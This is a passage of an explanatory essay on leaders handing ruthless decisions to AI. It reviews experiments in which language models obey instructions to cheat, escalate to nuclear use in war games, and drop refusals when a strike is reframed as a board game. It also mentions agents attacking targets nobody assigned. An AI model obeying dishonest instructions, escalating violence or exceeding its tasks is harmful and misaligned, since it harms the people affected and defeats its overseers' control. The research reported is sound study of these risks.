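A country's situation could produce the same pattern, since a state with hostile neighbours may both prefer leaders with military backgrounds and fight more wars. Horowitz and Stam tried to rule this out by controlling for how likely a leader was to have served, and by looking separately at leaders who came to power in the ways closest to random. Their results held, though statistical controls are weaker evidence than assigning leaders to countries at random would be. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) extend the argument in *What Motivates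 Leaders To Go To War* to family and occupation, which they think also shape a leader's attitude to risk.

These studies show who starts wars, not who gains from them. The clearest sign of selection comes from extremely autocratic countries and those with weak civilian control of the armed forces, where leaders with combat experience *were* more likely to use force. Horowitz and Stam attribute this partly to a struggle for power that favors people unusually willing to use violence. Such a struggle can keep putting bold people in power even if their boldness then leads the country to lose wars.

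## Handing ruthless decisions to AI instead of changing oneself

A manager who can't bring himself to make a ruthless decision can delegate it to an AI agent instead of overcoming his hesitation. Whether this works depends on whether the agent will do what he would not, and on how much of the decision he still has to make himself.

### Hiring someone less generous

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested delegation to people rather than AI. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

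Someone who hires an agent can get a ruthless decision without ordering one. Suppose a woman has $10 to divide and would feel obliged to give away $3 if she decided herself. She can choose among three agents, who gave away $4, $2 and nothing the last time they worked. If she hires the one who earned the most for his client, she keeps all $10, though she only chose the agent with the best results. Agents who want to be hired then have a reason to give away less, and each can excuse this by saying that the client would otherwise have picked someone harsher.

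### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating to a machine costs far less than hiring a person. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask machines to do when lying pays. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned the reported number in cents for each. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

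In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Picked past reports for the machine to learn from, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
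| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Turning a dial toward profit lets people cheat without putting the lie into words, as they would have to if they wrote a rule such as "when the die shows a two, report a six". Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

Some participants may not have realised that the machine would lie. This is unlikely to explain the results for the example sets, because when the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set, the most common answers were right. That explanation is harder to rule out for the dial. Changing the labels at its two ends made little difference, but that doesn't show what people expected "maximize profit" to lead to.

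A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and they were about as honest as those in the first experiment who had no choice. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but the share was about the same for every method. There was little sign that people delegated in order to cheat, though they had little reason to with at most a few dozen cents at stake. In a further study, participants chose an agent by looking at its past reports, as the woman in the example did. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

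### Who obeys

Köbis and colleagues then compared human and AI agents by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans.

The researchers paid 975 other people to follow the instructions, and many of them refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money. AI models refused less often. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

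The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money, declared their earnings, and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully in this task, compared with 95% in the die task. People obeyed roughly 25% to 40% across the two tasks.

The difference between how often people and AI agents agree to dishonest instructions matters more when a plan needs several of them. If three people in turn must carry out such an instruction, and each independently agrees 40% of the time, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time. With three AI agents that each agree 95% of the time, it succeeds about 86% of the time. East Germany's doping programme relied on people, and officials had to discipline those who objected.

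Warnings made the models less likely to obey requests to cheat. The most effective warning flatly prohibited misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. But a user who wants the model to cheat will not add the warning, so the company that supplies the model would have to foresee and prohibit each kind of cheating. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade. All four are now well behind the newest systems, so these results may be out of date.

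### Language models in war games

Reporting a die roll takes obedience but very little judgment. Leaders are more likely to want help dealing with a rival, and researchers have tested language models (AI systems that learn from and produce text) on this by having them play governments in a crisis.

In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models play a 14-day game, with each model controlling eight invented countries. Elbaum and Panter (2025) write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

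Elbaum and Panter reran part of the game with one small model and found that the model's escalation was easy to reduce. They almost halved its average escalation score by lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are. Telling it to write out its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. With that instruction the model took no nuclear actions, but it had taken only about six in ten games without the instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce a model's escalation, other words may well increase it.

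Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

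All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but Gemini was the only model to choose it, in one game. The other two wars happened because the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. In scenarios without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won six games out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

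*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary advice. It put real countries in the role of decision-maker in 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a short list of actions, five times for each version of a question. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but every model recommended actual use in less than 2%. The average share recommending threats or use was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

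The advice was also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking. If a model recommends the threat one time in five, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one recommendation.

### One model in three tests

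In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in an invented conflict. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose rival had none and could not retaliate. Launching a strike guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, without mentioning civilians or ethics.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up.

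| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised real countries on a single decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Payne | Led an invented country, no deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne | Led an invented country, with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons in every game |
| Touchent | Advised an invented country with a defenceless rival | Launched in 93% to 100% of attempts |

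Someone who delegated hard decisions to GPT-5.2 would get different behaviour depending on how they described the situation, so these results don't show how ruthless it is in general.

Language can also affect whether a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no strategic need to launch in Touchent's scenario, because its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of attempts in English and none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most attempts whatever the language.

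Claude also launched less often when it used moral language, which the prompt did not contain. In the 30 English attempts without a reasoning instruction, it launched in one of the 13 where it used words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The model wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so this doesn't prove that the moral words caused the restraint.

No lives are at stake in these tests, whereas participants in the mouse experiment knew that an animal's life depended on their choice. Touchent's instructions described the task as an academic game, and some leaders in Payne's scenarios were told that their opportunity might not come again, so a model that presses its advantage may be playing the role it was given. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders were not playing a game. Comparing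 the models with people in the same scenarios would be fairer, but Jensen and colleagues say that their benchmark lacks a human comparison. They cite, however, a 2024 war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### Keeping one's scruples

Delegating a ruthless decision to AI can benefit a person more than changing her own emotions. Suppose a ruthless act would bring an executive a gain of 10, but she refuses because doing it herself would cause guilt equivalent to a loss of 12. A drug that halved her guilt would reduce that loss to 6. If the drug's side effects and price amounted to a further loss of 3, she would come out ahead by 10 − 6 − 3 = 1. If she instead had an AI system make the decision and felt only a quarter of the guilt, she would come out ahead by 10 − 3 = 7.

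Delegation has other advantages over such a drug, if one existed. It affects only the decisions she hands over, so she can still be kind to her colleagues and her children. She can also stop at once, and she doesn't risk the overconfidence that modafinil seems to cause in tired people.

Whether delegating is better than taking the drug depends on how much guilt remains. If s is the share left after she delegates, she gains 10 − 12s, so delegating is better only when s is below 0.75. If she has to read about the people the decision will hurt and then sign it, s might be 0.9. She would then lose 0.8 by delegating, and the drug would again be the better choice.

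Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under such a commitment, a president could let an AI system analyse a crisis and recommend a strike, but would still have to approve it. A hesitant president might hesitate just as long over that approval, and a rival who knew this would have no more reason to fear a strike than if the president had no AI system.

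Approving a recommendation may still be easier than thinking of the act oneself. The system has already presented the strike as a reasonable option, and the president can tell himself that he followed expert advice. Köbis and colleagues found that people asked for far more cheating when they did not have to spell it out. But their participants did not have to approve each false report, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have brought back their scruples. An experiment that added an approval step to the dial would be a better guide to how leaders might behave.

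### When the machine holds back

A leader who turns to an AI adviser to get past his own caution may also find that it is more cautious than he is. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept showing restraint while its opponents took territory, and it lost. Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which rewards answers people find helpful and harmless, gave it a preference for avoiding escalation. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model.

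Outright refusal seems to be a weaker limit. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the same decision as a move in a board game, all nine models took part. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, had the most refusals and invalid answers in the benchmark, but it explicitly refused only five times in more than 47,000 responses.

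These were requests for advice in hypothetical cases, so a model might refuse more often if it controlled real weapons or had to send real dismissal letters. But a government could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, switching to another model or training its own. Refusal is more of an obstacle to someone who relies on one company's product and cannot change how it works, such as the head of a small firm.

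Human agents refuse for different reasons than AI systems do, and rewording a request is less likely to get past them. A doctor who thinks it is wrong to give steroids to a child will probably still think so if her superior calls them vitamins, provided she knows what they are. Replacing her with an obedient machine would remove a restraint that does not depend on her superior's feelings.

### Who answers for the result

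Hamman and colleagues suggest that people delegate partly to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish or unethical acts. The results from the dial are consistent with this, but the evidence that people feel less responsible is weaker. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions after each experiment and found no clear pattern. In both the die and the tax tasks, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. People may be less comfortable delegating a harmful act than their behaviour suggests, or they may have found delegating a nuisance.

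A person who feels less responsible for a decision is no less accountable for it. Köbis and colleagues describe two American cases in which software did something its users had not spelled out. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sold landlords a program for setting rents, over what it called an unlawful pricing scheme. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission approved an order against Rytr, whose writing tool had turned vague instructions into reviews with specific, false claims. In each case the authorities could pursue the company that sold the tool, even though no person had set each rent or written each review.

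Delegating to AI may make it harder to prove what the person who gave the instructions intended. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A written instruction to cheat can survive as a record, whereas a spoken remark to a deputy may not. But if the user only set a dial to "maximize profit", investigators would learn little about what the user wanted. They would also lose a source of testimony, because an AI agent would not cooperate out of conscience or to shorten a suspension, as Lance Armstrong's team-mates could.

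An agent can also go further than the person it acts for intended. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 called its planned strikes "strictly limited" to military targets, and the game's accident rule turned them into an all-out war. A leader who had approved those strikes could truthfully say he never wanted the war. If courts or voters accepted that defence, leaders would have a reason to give vague instructions and avoid asking what might go wrong. Holding leaders responsible for the risks they accept when they delegate, as well as for what they order, would remove much of that incentive and give hesitant leaders a good reason to keep hesitating.

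## Whether leaders would face this pressure when rivals control powerful AI

Leaders who can hand their harshest decisions to an AI system have less need to change themselves, but their rivals can do the same. If both sides have equally capable systems, the outcome may depend on the people who still have to approve what the systems propose.

### Two arguments about values and competition

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that AI could damage human values even if it did what its users wanted. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Rivals could also deliberately use AI to change each other's values. Dai expects attackers to have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a target has adopted the values they wanted, while defenders have to tell manipulation from useful information.

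Calling a change "corruption" assumes an ethical standard. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Asking the changed person doesn't settle the question, because someone who has lost his empathy may not miss it.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition selects against restraint. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects this selection to be strongest where AI systems adapt quickly and vary widely, or where economic or international competition is intense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, compares an AI system that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The first has fewer options, so if fines are small, companies that use the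 second will tend to beat the others.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that AI systems will become selfish, reasoning that people select them for being useful. This is somewhat reassuring about the systems but less so about their users, since a ruthless user might find a ruthless system very useful. The paper also warns that chatbots can make people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions more extreme by confirming them. A leader could become surer of himself in this way without deciding to change.

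None of this is quite the worry that rival leaders would deliberately alter their own emotions. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list that Dai wrote and Daniel Kokotajlo later updated, includes competition and the corruption of values but not deliberate self-alteration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, comes closer. It describes races in which conscientious competitors "adjust their attitudes downwards in order to keep up". It also suggests that neuroscience or brain implants might let people choose their own preferences, so that a religious believer could make himself almost unable to lose his faith, but it doesn't connect this to the races. The idea that leaders would alter themselves to keep up with rivals who have powerful AI is therefore based on an analogy with doping and similar cases, and no direct evidence supports it.

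### Why AI might add to the pressure

Powerful AI could make it much more valuable for a country to be ahead of its rivals. According to Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, military and national security leaders fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) could gain an insurmountable advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how a small lead might grow with an example of two economies that follow the same curve, e^(t²), but with one a single time period ahead. Growth on this curve keeps speeding up, so the leading economy is e^(2t+1) times the size of the other, which is about 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times after two.

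In the opening game, a drug is worth taking only if it makes winning likely enough, and a larger prize lowers the chance of winning required. With a cost of 3, raising the prize from 10 to 30 lowers the required chance from 0.8 to 0.6. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody knows the real ones.

AI could also make a leader's nerve matter less. Suppose a drug would let a leader win 90% of the contests that depend on nerve. The quality of the AI systems decides the rest, and each side wins half of those. If nerve decides a share f of all contests, the leader's overall chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.4f.

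| Prize | Chance of winning at which the drug starts to pay | Share of contests that nerve must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 7.5% |

A very large prize could therefore make the drug tempting even if the leader's nerve rarely mattered.

AI also reduces the time leaders have to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to speed up war until people can no longer make well-informed decisions quickly enough, which would push commanders to hand over control. If a government refuses to do so, human approval slows an otherwise fast process. Suppose its AI system takes 2 minutes to plan a response and the president takes 20 to approve it. Doubling the system's speed would save 1 minute, while doubling the president's would save 10. Political institutions are slower still. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares them in *Policy on the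 AI Exponential* to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, which preserves a restraint but also concentrates the pressure on whoever gives the approval.

Fear of defeat can make extreme risks look acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe that developing a weapon carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that going without it means a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapon would guarantee victory unless it caused extinction, a leader who compares the expected harm of each choice will build it unless he thinks extinction is at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Extinction would also kill the enemy's people and everyone in neutral countries, so a leader who lost empathy for them would find the gamble easier to accept.

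A leader might also benefit from appearing unable to back down. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a group that values many lives, its own included, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so technology that makes blackmail easier would favour callous groups. A leader who had visibly lost his concern for human life would be more frightening to bargain with. But they expect AI to make binding commitments possible, including commitments to retaliate even when retaliation hurts the country making them. A government with such a system could make its threats credible without altering anyone's emotions.

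### Why leaders might not follow

Better advice would probably help a leader more than weaker feelings would. Part of the benefit of good advice remains even when both sides have it, because two governments that judge each other's strength and intentions more accurately avoid some wars that neither wanted. But if both leaders lose their hesitation, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both countries lose a safeguard.

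The earlier sections also describe no drug that removes hesitation without drawbacks. Methylphenidate and modafinil made chess players think for longer, and modafinil made very tired people overconfident. In a Fortune opinion article (2023), a neuroscientist argued that AI should not have executive power because it lacks emotion, which is crucial for making decisions. If the argument is right, a leader who shed his emotions would share one of AI's weaknesses.

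Hesitation can also protect the other side. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. A rare technical fault had caused the alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues think the Soviets would probably have launched a counterstrike if he had reported it. American leaders would have had good reason to want more Soviet officers like him, whereas a cyclist gains little safety from a rival's caution.

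Rivals who could ruin each other have reason to negotiate. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But each side would still prefer to be the bolder one, so a shared interest in caution doesn't remove the temptation to alter themselves.

Colleagues and voters can also remove a leader who becomes reckless, as Margaret Thatcher's ministers did when she became overbearing. Powerful AI might weaken this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. A ruler with automated armed forces and officials that obeyed only him would need far fewer supporters. The risk of removal is therefore a strong reason for leaders not to edit themselves in a democracy that still relies on human ministers, soldiers and civil servants, but a weak one in a dictatorship that has replaced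 those people with AI.

### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies are already competing for a very large prize. Their behaviour is evidence about whether rivals restrain themselves, though it concerns organisations' rules and timetables rather than people's emotions.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that restraint was failing among AI companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but changed its structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later accepted that it too had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the values of such employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

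The record since then is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours, and Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, said Amodei was right.

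A company that lets in evaluators gives up some privacy but little speed, so this was the easiest part of the plan for rivals to copy. The rest requires companies and governments to limit the pace of progress together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thinks some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

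In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding shows how much a company can speed up while its chief executive worries about speed, though it doesn't show that Amodei broke his word, because he published his essay while METR was still doing its assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He also admitted that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published report, partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could help others go faster.

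On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account that quotes his posts, adds that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of the lead.

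Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. These releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show that his rivals refused to follow him. OpenAI had also published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text, and proposed that companies use this to measure the pace of progress.

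In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can encourage restraint as well as punish it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the doping game, taking the drug adds 2 to a rival's payoff when the prize is 10, so a reward of more than 2 for staying clean would end the dilemma. With a prize of 30, the reward would have to exceed 12. Good recruits might therefore be enough to make a company adopt a safety test, but not give up the lead.

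Amodei's account of his own company's influence is hard to check. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic has to race towards very powerful AI to set this example, which pushes others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Someone who wants everyone to slow down but won't stop alone reasons much like a cyclist in a doped race. Unlike that cyclist, Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for the others.

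Some worried employees left instead. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton left its safety team around the same time to work on independent evaluations. Through selection, departures like these can make a company's staff less hesitant on average. The effect may be small if only a few people leave, and Benton may influence the company from outside.

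### What could act as a brake

No test can show that a leader has lost a scruple, the way a blood test can show that he has taken amphetamine. Even for drugs, a larger prize makes deterrence harder. In the doping game, if a test catches half of all users, raising the prize from 10 to 30 raises the penalty needed to deter doping from above 4 to above 24. For a head of government, the only comparable penalty may be losing office.

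Disclosure could help, depending on who is told and what they are told. BioEdge (2025) describes proposals for "neurorights", under which consent forms for devices that act on the brain would warn of changes in mood, personality and sense of self, and international treaties would protect people's identity. Such a warning protects patients who don't want to change, but a leader who wanted to become colder might see the change as the benefit.

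Telling the leader's colleagues would do more, since Kennedy's cabinet could not object to injections it knew nothing about. Telling the public carries a risk, because a leader who announced that he had dulled his fear would give his rivals a reason to do the same. Secrecy has probably limited this indirect pressure between heads of government. Telling a cabinet or an independent panel in confidence would avoid the problem as long as nobody leaked it.

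Medical review would need doctors whom the leader could not dismiss. Kennedy's doctors, for example, could appeal only to Kennedy. The evaluators inside AI companies are a possible model because they have continuing access, check what people actually do, and can report incidents. A similar team could inspect a leader's prescriptions, which would have uncovered the White House clinic's loose handling of modafinil much sooner.

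Reviewing a leader's character is far less reliable. Suppose 5 leaders in 100 have altered themselves, and reviewers detect 80% of them but wrongly accuse 10% of the others. They would accuse about 14 leaders, only 4 of whom had altered themselves. Many of the rest might have grown bolder with experience or faced a more dangerous world. Rivals within the government could exploit such accusations. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a related complaint about Amodei's plans for regulation, quoted in Freedom Bunker, that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it.

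Requiring several people to agree on a decision can protect against a leader's altered judgment even if nobody notices the change. Suppose a leader who has lost his hesitation would approve a rash attack 80% of the time, and each of two unchanged colleagues would approve it 20% of the time. If all three must agree and they judge independently, the attack goes ahead 3.2% of the time. The protection shrinks if the colleagues rely on the same AI adviser. If both simply followed its recommendation, and it recommended the attack 20% of the time, the attack would go ahead 16% of the time. Giving each colleague separate advice would therefore be worth some extra money or effort.

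A compulsory delay would instead remove the reward for hesitating less. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to make the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. Governments could impose similar delays on large mergers or mass dismissals, so that an executive who decided in an hour would gain nothing over one who took a week. Rival states could also agree to delay some military steps, such as giving an AI system control of a new weapon, if each could verify that the other complied. But they could not delay responding to an attack already under way, when a leader who hesitates has the most to lose.
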